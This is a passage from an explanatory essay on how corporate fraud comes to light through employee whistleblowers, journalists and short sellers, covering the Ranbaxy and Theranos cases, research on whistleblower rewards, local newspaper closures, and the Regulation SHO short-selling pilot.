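An employee who takes information to a reporter depends on an editor to publish it, and reputable newspapers don't pay for information. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried several ways to earn money from what he knew. He began to short the company's shares but stopped when he realised that he was breaking insider-trading rules. He approached a short seller, who paid him nothing, and a newspaper, which refused to pay. The government would not hire him, but a lawyer for investors gave him a small consulting contract.

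The law also protects employees who go to the press less well than those who go to a regulator. Boeing fired two internal auditors for passing information about its accounting controls to a Seattle newspaper, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover leaks to the media. People still go to reporters, often after reporting internally has failed. Tyler Shultz at the blood-testing company Theranos and Pav Gill at the payments company Wirecard both raised concerns internally before they helped reporters. Shultz's colleague Erika Cheung also wrote to the regulator of medical laboratories.

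### Whether rewards breed false claims

Rewards seem to bring employees forward. In Dyck and colleagues' data, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care (7 of 17) and 14 percent elsewhere (19 of 135). The difference is statistically significant, but a couple of cases either way would change the health care figure considerably. Critics worry that rewards also attract opportunists who accuse honest companies in the hope of a payout.

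Two explanations for the gap other than money found little support. People who work in medicine might have stronger moral feelings about fraud, but employees in other sensitive, regulated industries were no more likely to blow the whistle. Health-care staff might also be closer to executives and so see more. Companies with fewer layers of management did have more employee whistleblowers, but taking this into account did not shrink the health-care effect.

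Health care also had a smaller share of frivolous suits than other industries. This is weak evidence that rewards don't encourage false accusations, though Dyck and colleagues take it as evidence of that. Investors, who don't receive whistleblower rewards, filed the frivolous suits, which the researchers had screened out of their sample. An employee's baseless claim against a hospital company would not appear in these figures unless the share price also fell.

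Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied suits filed by employees under the False Claims Act. They compared federal appeals courts that treat whistleblowers more generously, which makes a reward more likely, with those that treat them less generously. Where the financial incentives were stronger, people filed more suits, the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If stronger incentives had mostly attracted opportunists, both shares should have fallen. The government's decision to join is more convincing evidence of a suit's quality than a settlement, because some companies settle weak cases to avoid a trial.

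*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) matched government records of employees' allegations to the enforcement cases that followed. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties against companies were roughly $90 million higher, executives received prison sentences about two years longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner. Whistleblowers may be drawn to the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway, and the study could adjust for this only with measured characteristics. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most insiders waste regulators' time.

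Rewards bring in a lot of worthless material. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips that the SEC received in 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say artificial intelligence is causing a surge of tips, some of which might turn into compelling cases. The lawyers have an interest in saying so, and a surge makes it harder for staff to spot the good tips. The main burden of false claims probably falls on the staff who sort the tips, because companies don't pay a penalty until the SEC has investigated and brought a case.

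### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

The engineer Dinesh Thakur worked for the American drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb before joining Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, in 2003. In *Dirty Medicine*, an article for *Fortune*, Katherine Eban (2013) reconstructed what he found there. Ranbaxy sold generic drugs, which are cheap copies of branded medicines. To get a generic approved, a company has to show regulators that the drug works like the original and stays stable in storage.

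In August 2004 Thakur's manager, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to check the data that Ranbaxy had given regulators around the world. Inspectors from the World Health Organization had found problems at an outside laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and Kumar, who had recently joined the company to run research, wanted to know how widespread the problems were. Thakur's team went through the files market by market and found that the company had invented or manipulated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries.

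Kumar presented the findings to a committee of directors and resigned soon afterwards. Ranbaxy's auditors then arrived in Thakur's department, and the company accused him of looking at pornography on his work computer, which he denied. Thakur resigned in April 2005. Until then he had reported only internally, to the people who had the most to lose from his report.

In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name. Inspectors visited one of Ranbaxy's main factories, at Paonta Sahib in northern India, in February 2006. The FDA sent the company a warning letter that June, and federal agents searched its New Jersey offices in February 2007. Thakur filed a qui tam suit in Maryland two months later. He had first contacted the FDA almost two years before he sued, so the reward can't explain why he did so, but it may have helped him stay with the case.

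Ranbaxy kept selling drugs in the United States throughout this time. In September 2008, three years after Thakur's first message, the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 medicines from two of its Indian factories. In November 2011 the agency allowed Ranbaxy to launch the first generic version of Lipitor, the cholesterol drug, from a plant in New Jersey.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. It admitted selling adulterated drugs and giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, some of which it had run weeks or months later than it claimed. Thakur had first told the regulator nearly eight years earlier. He received about $48.6 million through a suit he could bring only because government health programmes had paid for the pills.

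## Journalists, and how Theranos was exposed

Unlike Thakur, who had to wait for a regulator to act in the Ranbaxy case, reporters can tell the public about a failure themselves, but they cannot force a company to hand over documents or let them into a laboratory.

### From a tip to a published story

Suppose the billing clerk at Calder, the invented pump maker, sends a reporter her list of the 60 clinics that never pay and the three addresses they share. He can't publish it yet, because the list could be forged or the clerk could have misread it. The addresses might belong to a billing agency that handles paperwork for many small clinics.

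He first looks for a second source who knows about the clinics from a different position, such as a driver who has never delivered a pump to any of them. Two clerks who heard the same rumour could both be wrong for the same reason. He also asks for documents, which a company finds harder to dismiss than the memory of a former employee with a possible grudge. Then he looks for something he can check without help from insiders, such as by driving to the three addresses or searching the state's register of licensed clinics for the 60 names.

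A lawyer for the newspaper goes through the draft and asks what evidence the paper could show a court for each claim. Anonymous sources make this harder, because a reporter who has promised to protect someone can't call that person as a witness. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel has to prove that the newspaper knew its claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This rule began with the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In England, a newspaper that defends a story as true has to prove it. A lawsuit can be expensive even if the newspaper wins.

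Finally, the reporter sends his findings to Calder and asks for its response. The company may have an innocent explanation that saves him from a serious mistake. It may also threaten to sue, or work out from his questions who talked to him. If only four people saw the list of addresses, asking about it puts all four under suspicion.

All this takes months, and many tips come to nothing. A reporter who covers an industry also needs its executives to return his calls, and they may stop once he has accused one of them of fraud. The *Financial Times* spent years fending off legal threats over its reporting on Wirecard. The reporter may get a scoop in return, but a scoop about Calder, with its 400 clinics, might not be worth the trouble.

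### How often reporters get there first

For *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006), Miller searched an electronic archive of nearly 8,000 publications for early stories about 263 cases of accounting fraud that the SEC had pursued between 1987 and 2002. In 75 of the cases, or 29 percent, a publication had alleged the fraud before the company or the SEC announced anything, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007).

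Most of these stories repeated allegations from analysts or lawsuits. Reporters did the original work, largely with non-public sources, in just over 10 percent of the 263 cases, or fewer than two a year. Dyck and colleagues, using a different sample and different rules, credited the media with a similar share, 20 of their 216 cases (9 percent).

One of the original stories came from Herb Greenberg, the *San Francisco Chronicle* columnist who also spotted the drop in revenue at US Robotics. In the mid-1990s he noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices that gave only a telephone number. He rang the number and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while telling the public that it was doing well. Greenberg wrote five of the 75 early stories, and no other reporter in the study wrote more than one. The *Wall Street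 Journal* and its sister news service, Dow Jones, published 14 between them. General national newspapers published only two, although the archive held just 90 days of the *New York Times*, so Miller may have missed some of that paper's work.

Share prices fell by 12.6 percent on average when a story contained new information and barely moved when it repeated something already public. This suggests that investors learned something from the original stories, while the others mostly gave a wider audience to allegations that traders had already taken into account.

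The sample makes it hard to judge how good the press is at finding fraud. The SEC may publicise mainly its most egregious cases. One of its officials said in the early 1990s that about a third of its leads came from the financial press. Some of the frauds are therefore probably in the sample because a reporter had written about them, which would inflate the share that the press exposed first. Miller also counted only frauds that the SEC went on to pursue, so his figures leave out honest companies that reporters wrongly accused and frauds they exposed that the SEC ignored.

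A story can also matter a great deal when someone else made the underlying discovery. Tippie College of Business (2021) recounts how the *Wall Street Journal* won a Pulitzer Prize for a series on the backdating of stock options, which it published in 2006 and 2007. An option lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it, so a company that pretends to have granted it on an earlier day, when the price was lower, gives the executive a hidden bonus. In 2005, the finance professor Erik Lie had published statistical evidence that a significant number of companies were doing this. The *Journal*'s reporters used the pattern he found to investigate particular companies, and investors then sued.

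### When a local newspaper closes

Counts of exposed frauds leave out the misconduct that newspapers prevent. A factory manager who expects the local paper to report a chemical spill may take more care to avoid one, but no database records spills that were avoided. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, looked for this effect by studying closures of American local newspapers between 2003 and 2015.

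They had reason to doubt they would find one. Local papers get about 60 percent of their revenue from advertising, and earlier research had found that they slant their coverage in favour of local companies. Their readers may work for those companies, and most papers have few reporters to spare for investigations.

The researchers collected 26,450 violations at 10,647 factories, shops, offices and other sites that belonged to 1,383 listed companies. The violations ranged from unsafe workplaces and pollution to securities fraud, and one of 44 federal agencies had penalized each one. For sites that lost a local newspaper, the researchers measured the change in violations after the closure and subtracted the change at sites elsewhere, including other sites of the same company. If violations had risen by 5 percent near the closed paper and by 4 percent elsewhere, they would attribute one percentage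 point of the rise to the closure.

Violations rose by 1.1 percent in the three years after a newspaper closed, and penalties rose by 15.2 percent. Economic decline could both close a town's newspaper and lead its factories to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues ran further tests. The increase was concentrated at large companies and those with a lot of local press coverage, even though less visible companies in the same county faced the same economy. It was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper. Finally, the researchers looked at closures made more likely by Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income from newspapers as it expanded from city to city but had no obvious effect on how factories behaved. Misconduct rose after these closures too.

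Together these tests make it unlikely that economic conditions caused both the closures and the violations. The rise in the number of violations is small, however, and a few heavy fines may explain part of the larger rise in penalties. The researchers could count only violations that an agency had found, and they think the true increase is probably larger. If agencies get some of their leads from newspapers, they would miss some of the misconduct that a closure causes. The result is evidence that companies behave worse after the local paper closes, but it doesn't measure how many failures local reporters uncover.

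### What the staff of Theranos knew

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos at 19. She claimed its technology could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Duffy and Gold (2026) report in *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* that the company raised $945 million and that investors valued it at $9 billion. From 2013 it sold tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies, mainly in Arizona.

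The press helped build Theranos's reputation. RealClearHealth's *The Secret Culprit in the Theranos Mess* (2016) describes television presenters and technology bloggers who largely repeated the story Holmes told them, sometimes point by point. The *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages published an admiring interview in September 2013. Theranos could easily control this coverage because the reporters got all their information from the company.

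The laboratory's staff already knew that the story was false. Theranos's own device, the Edison, handled about a dozen kinds of test, and the laboratory ran the rest on other manufacturers' conventional machines. The Edison was also unreliable. Laboratories check a machine by testing a sample whose contents they know, and they are not supposed to use the machine on patients' blood if the result is too far off. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two recent graduates who worked at Theranos, saw the Edison fail these checks repeatedly.

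In April 2014 Shultz wrote to Holmes about the problems. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent him a contemptuous reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung, who had raised her own concerns with Balwani, left at about the same time. Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board, but Shultz could not persuade him that something was wrong. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, also left. He later testified that he had repeatedly warned Holmes about the device and had told her that its potassium, sodium and glucose results were unreliable, as Dark Daily reported during her trial.

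These three had everything they needed to prove the fraud except an audience that would act on it. They had also signed confidentiality agreements.

### The scientists who doubted

Outside the company, doctors and scientists became suspicious because they couldn't find any evidence that the technology worked. In December 2014 Ken Auletta noted in a *New Yorker* profile of Holmes that Theranos had published nothing in peer-reviewed journals. Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, read the profile and wrote on his blog that he would be sceptical of the company's claims until someone proved them. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that he had found plenty about Theranos in newspapers and business magazines but nothing in the biomedical literature. He called this kind of work "stealth research".

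Ioannidis had the expertise and a large audience of doctors, but no access to the laboratory. He could say that Theranos had not shown its tests worked, but the same would have been true of an honest company protecting its trade secrets.

Clapper had fewer readers, but early in 2015 he called John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had recently finished a year-long project on Medicare fraud. Carreyrou had read the same profile and found it odd that someone could leave university after a year and a half and invent a new kind of medical test. According to Dark Daily, he later said, "Without Adam Clapper, I am almost 100% sure that I wouldn't have done anything."

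### Carreyrou's investigation

Clapper's information was second-hand, so Carreyrou needed someone who had worked in the laboratory. Rosendorff became what Carreyrou calls his first and most important source. Shultz and Cheung also spoke to Carreyrou, and Shultz gave him copies of his own emails with Holmes and Balwani, so the *Journal* could show that the company's leaders had known about the problems. In a talk reported by the ONA Student Newsroom (2018), Carreyrou advised other journalists to spend hours or even weeks with a source and not to press for information in the first or second conversation.

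He also tested Theranos himself. Vesely reports in *Don't believe the hype* that he travelled to Arizona in the spring of 2015 to look for patients. While there, he had his own blood tested by Theranos and by LabCorp, a conventional laboratory. In *Bad Blood* (2018), his book on the case, he writes that Theranos marked four of his results as abnormal that LabCorp found normal. This was weak evidence on its own, since any two laboratories will sometimes disagree. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai later ran a larger comparison. In July 2015 they sent 60 healthy adults to Theranos and two conventional laboratories, and Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as the others. The researchers needed no inside source, because Theranos sold its tests directly to the public.

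Theranos tried to stop the story. In May 2015, lawyers from Boies Schiller, the firm of the litigator David Boies, surprised Shultz at his grandfather's house with a court order and a letter accusing him of disclosing trade secrets. He refused to sign the statement the company wanted, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. In June a man handed Cheung a letter threatening to sue her. The letter had a temporary address on it that she had given to almost nobody, so she concluded that the company was having her followed. Theranos managers also visited doctors in Arizona who had talked to Carreyrou, and two of them signed statements taking back what they had said.

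Boies and other lawyers met Carreyrou, his editor and a lawyer for the newspaper that June, and threatened to sue the *Journal* as well. Holmes, who had refused Carreyrou an interview, complained to Rupert Murdoch, whose company owns the newspaper. Murdoch had invested about $125 million in Theranos but left the decision to the editors. A smaller newspaper, or one whose owner interfered, might have dropped the story. Carreyrou told the student reporters that he worried most that the company would succeed in discrediting the story.

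### The complaint, the article and the inspection

A state inspector had already visited Theranos in December 2013. According to *Bad Blood*, managers showed her the part of the laboratory that held the conventional machines and kept her away from the Edisons. She had the legal power to inspect them but didn't know there was anything to look for.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. She described how the company handled its failed checks, so the agency knew which records to request. Two CMS inspectors arrived at the laboratory in Newark, California, within days, on 22 September.

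The *Journal* published Carreyrou's first article on its front page on 15 October 2015, about eight months after Clapper's call. It reported that Theranos used the Edison for only a small fraction of its tests and that former employees doubted the device's accuracy. Holmes went on television to deny the report. KQED reported that the company called one of the *Journal*'s stories "inaccurate, misleading and defamatory". Readers had to decide whether to believe a famous founder or people whose names they mostly didn't know.

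The CMS inspectors could settle the argument because they had seen the laboratory's own records. According to those records, the Edison had failed its quality checks more than 30 percent of the time, Carreyrou told WHYY's *Tough times for Silicon Valley’s diagnostic wunderkind and her multi-billion dollar company*. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that problems at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. That spring the company voided every result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015 and sent doctors and patients tens of thousands of corrected reports. Some of those patients had already made medical decisions based on the original results. In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos dissolved in 2018.

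Under the rules that Dyck and colleagues used, an employee would probably get the credit for exposing Theranos, because Carreyrou's story relied on inside sources, although most people credit him. The article did not cause the inspection, which began three weeks earlier. CMS might well have closed the laboratory without the *Journal*'s reporting, though investors and patients would probably have taken longer to learn why. Cheung and Shultz had left the company by the spring of 2014, but little happened until Clapper, who had never worked there, called a reporter.

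A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors. Her appeal failed but her sentence was cut, and she is due to move from prison to a halfway house in August 2027 and complete her sentence in February 2030, according to Infobae's *Elizabeth Holmes, condenada por el fraude millonario con análisis de sangre* (2026).

### Why nobody could bet against Theranos

Short sellers played no part in exposing Theranos, although it would have been an attractive target. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, which requires owners willing to lend, a market in which to sell, and enough shares on offer to be sure of buying them back. Large investors in listed companies routinely lend their shares, and a stock exchange provides the market.

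Theranos was a private company. A small group of investors held its shares, no exchange traded them, and the law restricts the resale of privately sold shares. A contract quoted in a 2026 court decision, which is reproduced in Reason's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026), required investors to confirm that they could afford to hold their shares indefinitely and to lose all their money. An investor who saw through Holmes's claims could decline to buy, but could not profit from telling anyone else. Existing investors had a reason to hope that nobody would ask questions, since the price paid by the next group of investors would set the value of their shares.

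For the same reason, Theranos had no falling share price to warn the public, as Equity Funding did, and no stock-market analysts following it. It also did not have to publish audited accounts, as a listed company must. Published accounts would have made a large difference. When the SEC charged Holmes in 2018, it alleged that she had told investors Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014. Its actual revenue that year was little more than $100,000.

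## Short sellers: how they profit from finding fraud, and whether they find it

Calder, the invented pump maker, is a listed company, so the short seller who noticed that its sales were growing faster than the cash from its customers can bet that its share price will fall. Nobody could do this with Theranos, which was private. The short seller can profit without a regulator or jury agreeing with her, but other investors must come to share her doubts while she can still afford to keep the bet open.

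### A short sale in numbers

Suppose she borrows 100,000 Calder shares through her broker and sells them at $50. She receives $5 million and owes the lender 100,000 shares, whatever they cost when she has to return them. The lender may be an institution or the broker itself, which can lend its customers' shares with their permission (Lamont 2012, *Go Down Fighting*). The lender charges a daily fee set by supply and demand. Shares in most large companies are cheap to borrow, but those in small companies, or in companies that many people want to bet against, can be expensive or impossible to get. If borrowing Calder shares cost 10 percent a year, she would pay about $500,000 a year at the starting price, and more if the price rose, because lenders charge the fee on the shares' current value.

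Calder's next results look excellent, partly because they count the 60 clinics that don't exist, and the shares rise to $80. Buying them back would now cost $8 million, so she has a paper loss of $3 million. To make sure she can pay, the broker holds on to the $5 million from the sale, and US rules make her deposit another $2.5 million of her own at the start. She then has to keep at least 130 percent of the shares' current value in the account. Her $7.5 million is no longer enough once the price passes about $58. At $80 she needs $10.4 million, so she has to find another $2.9 million.

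Suppose she finds it. A year later Calder admits that the sales were false, and the shares fall to $5. She buys 100,000 of them for $500,000, returns them to the lender and makes $4.5 million, less a borrowing fee of several hundred thousand dollars.

If she can't find the money, the broker buys the shares back at $80 and she loses $3 million. She was right about the fraud but gains nothing when the shares fall to $5. She can suffer the same loss if the lender asks for its shares back, as it must if it sells them, and nobody else will lend her any. An investor who buys Calder shares at $50 can lose at most $50 a share and can wait as long as he likes. The short seller can gain at most $50 a share, has no limit on her losses, and owes more the longer the fraud succeeds. Even someone certain that a company is lying may therefore decide not to short its shares if the lie could last another four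 years.

Companies sometimes try to force short sellers out. One of Lamont's cases was Solv-Ex, which claimed to have an economical way of extracting oil from tar sands. Short sellers called it a fraud. On 5 February 1996 the company wrote to shareholders suggesting that they ask their brokers for their share certificates, which would have stopped the brokers from lending the shares to short sellers. The price rose from $24.875 just before the letter to $35.375 on 21 February. Anyone who had sold 100,000 shares short at the lower price would have lost more than $1 million on paper. Solv-Ex went bankrupt the next year, and in 2000 a court ruled that it had defrauded investors. Lamont found weak evidence at best that such squeezes usually raise the price, even briefly, but a short seller can't know in advance whether a particular one will.

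Few investors take these risks. Lamont cites 2004 research finding that only about 30 percent of US mutual funds could sell short under their own rules, and only 2 percent did. Hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, face fewer restrictions and do most of the short selling.

### Staying quiet or going public

Once a short seller has built her position, she wants everyone else to learn what she knows, because borrowing fees and the risk that the lender will recall the shares mount up while she waits. Until then she has reason to keep quiet. The company could sue her, and other short sellers might follow her, compete to borrow the same shares and push up the fee.

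A big shareholder can complain to the managers in private and profit if they fix the problem. If the short seller did the same and Calder quietly stopped inventing sales, much of her profit could disappear. Appel and Fos (2020), in *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds*, give this as a reason for funds to accuse companies in public. They searched newspapers, newswires, blogs and television transcripts and found 252 public campaigns by 51 hedge funds between 1996 and 2015. Campaigns rose from fewer than ten a year before 2008 to 45 in 2015. Fraud was one of the most common allegations, along with overvaluation, trouble in the industry and defective products or business models.

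In May 2002 the hedge fund manager David Einhorn told an investment conference that he was shorting Allied Capital, a finance company, because of its questionable accounting. The shares fell more than 10 percent the next day, and within a month short interest had risen six-fold. The SEC later opened an investigation that covered many of the short sellers' criticisms. In 2007 the agency found that Allied had failed to keep records that properly supported the values it had put on its investments.

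### Short interest before a fraud comes out

Most short sellers never make their case in public, so researchers study them through figures for short interest. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2007), in *Which Shorts Are Informed?*, studied orders on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2004 and found that heavily shorted shares did worse than lightly shorted ones by an average of 1.16 percent over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for risk. Short sellers as a group evidently know something about the companies they short, but it could be that a new product is selling badly rather than that the company is hiding fraud.

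Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, examined 454 companies that the SEC sanctioned for misrepresenting their accounts, in cases from 1988 to 2005. When news of the misconduct first came out, the shares fell by 18.2 percent on average. A fall of that size would take about $9 off Calder's $50 shares and earn $910,000 for someone who had shorted 100,000 of them, so the fall to $5 in the example produces an unusually large profit.

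Raw short interest would have been misleading because it varies by type of company and over time. Karpoff and Lou therefore calculated abnormal short interest, which is a company's actual short interest minus the level they would expect for a company with similar characteristics, such as size, recent share returns and market price relative to the book value of its assets. If short sellers have sold 4 percent of Calder's shares and the expected figure is 2.5 percent, its abnormal short interest is 1.5 percentage points.

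Abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. Luck doesn't easily explain this pattern, and neither does pessimism about expensive shares, which would give short sellers no reason to concentrate on the worst frauds.

Frauds also came out sooner at companies with more short selling. Karpoff and Lou found that misconduct became public about eight months earlier at a company at the 75th percentile of abnormal short interest than at one at the 25th.

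Karpoff and Lou also asked whether short selling helped or harmed other investors. A false profit figure inflates the share price, and they found that short selling reduced the inflation. If Calder's shares reach $76 instead of $80, someone who buys at the top loses $4 a share less when the truth comes out. If it comes out eight months sooner, fewer people buy at the inflated price. Karpoff and Lou concluded that short sellers benefit investors who have never heard of them. Some of the buyers' gain comes at the expense of people who would have sold at the higher price, but those sellers had no claim to a price based on a lie.

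The sample contains only frauds that the SEC found and punished, so it can't show how many frauds short sellers missed. It also provides little evidence of how useful a rise in short interest would be for finding fraud. Investors short companies that are overpriced, losing customers or low on cash, and most of those companies publish honest accounts. A regulator that opened an investigation wherever short interest was abnormally high would spend most of its time on companies with honest accounts.

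### Speeding discovery or anticipating it

Short sellers could help expose frauds sooner by passing what they know to reporters and regulators, publishing it themselves, or pushing down the share price until lenders and directors start asking questions. Equity Funding's falling share price prompted such questions in 1973.

Short sellers may also choose frauds that are about to come out anyway, since they pay a fee every day and may not survive a long wait. One might hear that Calder's finance director has resigned, that the auditor is asking for more time or that the clerk has hired a lawyer. Short interest would then rise before the exposure without causing it, and companies with more short interest would be exposed sooner. Or the same suspicious accounts might attract short sellers and reporters separately, which is the weakness in Dyck and colleagues' rule for crediting short sellers.

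Karpoff and Lou's comparison can't fully separate these explanations, because short sellers chose which companies to bet against. An experiment would need to change the amount of short selling at randomly chosen companies and then count the frauds that came out. The SEC once ran something that resembled such an experiment.

### The Regulation SHO pilot

Since 1938 a rule had limited short sales while a share price was falling. On the New York Stock Exchange, if the last trade was at $28.05 and buyers were offering at most $28.00, a short seller had to wait until somebody would pay $28.05. The Nasdaq exchange had a similar but weaker rule.

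In 2004 the SEC adopted Regulation SHO, which included a pilot that suspended these rules for some companies. To choose them, the SEC took the Russell 3000, an index of 3,000 large and small US companies, ranked the shares on each exchange by trading volume and picked every third one, according to *Natural experiments revisited*, a chapter of an online accounting textbook. This gave 986 pilot companies, and the rules stayed in force for the other 2,000 or so. The pilot ran from May 2005 until July 2007, when the SEC abolished the rules for everyone.

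Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found fewer signs of manipulated earnings at the pilot companies. Discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that has not arrived as cash and that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain, fell. The companies also became less likely to narrowly beat their earnings targets. Both measures returned to their old levels when the pilot ended. Most importantly for whether short sellers find fraud, the pilot companies were more likely to be caught for frauds they had started before the pilot. The SEC had chosen the companies arbitrarily, so this difference could hardly have come from short sellers picking frauds that were about to surface.

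Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, doubted that the pilot could have had such effects. By 2005 the old rules delayed a short sale by minutes at most, and exchanges had cut the smallest price step from 12.5 cents to one cent, which shortened the delay further. Some trading venues didn't apply the rules at all. The delay might matter to a trader who buys and sells within the hour, but it wouldn't matter to someone who expects Calder to collapse next year.

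The short-interest figures support this. Black and colleagues followed 2,610 companies and found that the gap in short interest between the pilot companies and the rest changed by 0.04 percentage points during the pilot, which could easily be due to chance. When the SEC lifted the rules for the remaining companies in 2007, their short interest didn't catch up with the pilot companies', because it hadn't fallen behind during the pilot. Earlier researchers had found more short-sale trading in the pilot shares, but traders who close their positions quickly can produce that without anyone betting against the company over a longer period.

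Fang and colleagues argued that managers cleaned up their accounts because they feared short sellers, which could be true even if no more short sellers came. Black and colleagues searched the business press and the letters that the SEC received about the pilot, and found no sign that managers had opposed it. By contrast, managers lobbied Congress after accounting rule-makers proposed in 1993 that companies should count employees' stock options as an expense. Managers may have feared short sellers without saying so, but the lack of visible opposition makes a widespread change of behaviour less plausible.

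Black and colleagues then repeated the earnings test, in which Fang and colleagues had compared each company's discretionary accruals with those of another company that had been about as profitable the year before. Black and colleagues reproduced the result using the original data and code, but it was no longer statistically significant when they matched companies on the current year's profitability instead. It also did not hold in a larger sample that followed the SEC's rules for the pilot more closely. They had settled their definitions for that sample before running any tests.

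Researchers have also tested the pilot for so many effects that some would appear by chance. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a hundred tests of a treatment with no effect should produce about five false positives. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023) showed that many of the published results from Regulation SHO disappear after a correction for this problem. By 2025, more than 80 studies had reported indirect effects of the pilot on companies. *The Road to False Positives* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested the main results of ten of them with one simple method, and none held up.

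The 2024 re-analysis of Fang and colleagues concentrated on their earnings result, not on their finding that pilot companies were caught more often. But that second finding now lacks an explanation. If the pilot brought no more long-term short sellers and gave managers little to fear, it is hard to see why it would have exposed old frauds. Doubts about the finding don't count against short sellers, because an experiment that doesn't change how many investors bet on a company's collapse can't show what those investors achieve. The best evidence that short sellers speed up discovery is still Karpoff and Lou's comparison, which is ambiguous about cause.

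### False rumours and published reports

The profit that motivates short sellers to look for fraud also gives them a reason to invent it. Suppose a short seller posts under a made-up name that Calder's pumps have killed six patients. The shares drop from $50 to $44, and he buys back the ones he shorted. He doesn't have to hold his position for long, because the price falls as soon as the lie spreads. A week later, Calder shows that the story is false and the price recovers. Deliberately spreading the lie is securities fraud, but someone has to identify him before he can be punished.

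Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large US companies published between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then sharply recovered, as one would expect if many of the claims were false or exaggerated. A recovery doesn't prove that a particular author lied, since investors may overreact to fair criticism. Mitts linked the pattern to trading in options, contracts that can pay off when a share price falls, and estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion. By comparing writing styles, he also found that authors changed pseudonyms once readers stopped believing them, whereas an honest analyst has little reason to give up a trusted name.

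Share prices behaved differently in the campaigns that Appel and Fos collected, which hedge funds conducted under their own names. The target's shares fell by about 3 percent relative to the market from ten trading days before the announcement to ten days after it, and the loss grew to more than 7 percent by 100 days after it. Over the longer period, specific accusations, such as fraud, led to a loss of about 9 percent, compared with about 1 percent for general complaints that a company was overvalued. Investors were also more likely to sue the target after a campaign.

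Funds might announce their positions just as bad news is arriving, which would make their accusations seem to move share prices more than they do. To test this, Appel and Fos looked separately at campaigns launched at investment conferences, whose dates organisers set in advance, and found similar price falls. It was harder for them to rule out the possibility that the press reports mainly the campaigns that move prices.

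A lasting fall in the share price does not prove that the accusation was true. Investors may keep believing a false accusation, and a true one may concern a minor matter. Courts and regulators check only a fraction of the reports, often years later, and their findings can be mixed even for the same author. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research, a small New York short seller, accused the truck maker Nikola of deceiving investors. Among other things, Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill to suggest it could drive under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025. In January 2023 Hindenburg accused India's Adani Group of manipulating its share prices and accounts. The group denied it, and in September 2025 India's market regulator dismissed some of the allegations.

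Another clue is how shares perform after a company fights short sellers. Lamont searched news reports and press releases up to June 2002 and found 266 companies that had sued short sellers, accused them of crimes, hired private investigators or tried to stop shareholders from lending their shares. Over the next year, these companies' shares trailed the market by about 2 percent a month, or more than a fifth in total. One short seller in the sample said that louder protests from a company made it a better short.

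Many of these companies were simply overpriced. Lamont's explanation is that the attacks made shorting harder, so optimists set the price, which fell only slowly to what the shares were worth. He also suggests, but doesn't test, that managers who know their shares are worth the price have less reason to fight. Either way, an investor who sees a company sue its critics should become more suspicious of it, but she can't tell from a low return over a year whether the company is a fraud, like Solv-Ex, or an honest business that was overpriced.

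### Fewer public accusers

Some of the best-known short sellers have left the business. Jim Chanos, who had bet against Enron, announced in November 2023 that he was closing his main hedge funds. Nathan Anderson, Hindenburg's founder, said in January 2025 that he would close the firm. He cited the intensity of the work and said no particular threat had led to the decision. Short sellers who trade quietly don't announce when they stop, so these departures show only that fewer prominent people are willing to publish accusations under their own names.

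US law doesn't require short sellers to disclose their positions to the public, but European Union rules require them to publish large positions under their names. Two 2016 studies that Appel and Fos cite found that mandatory disclosure reduced short selling.

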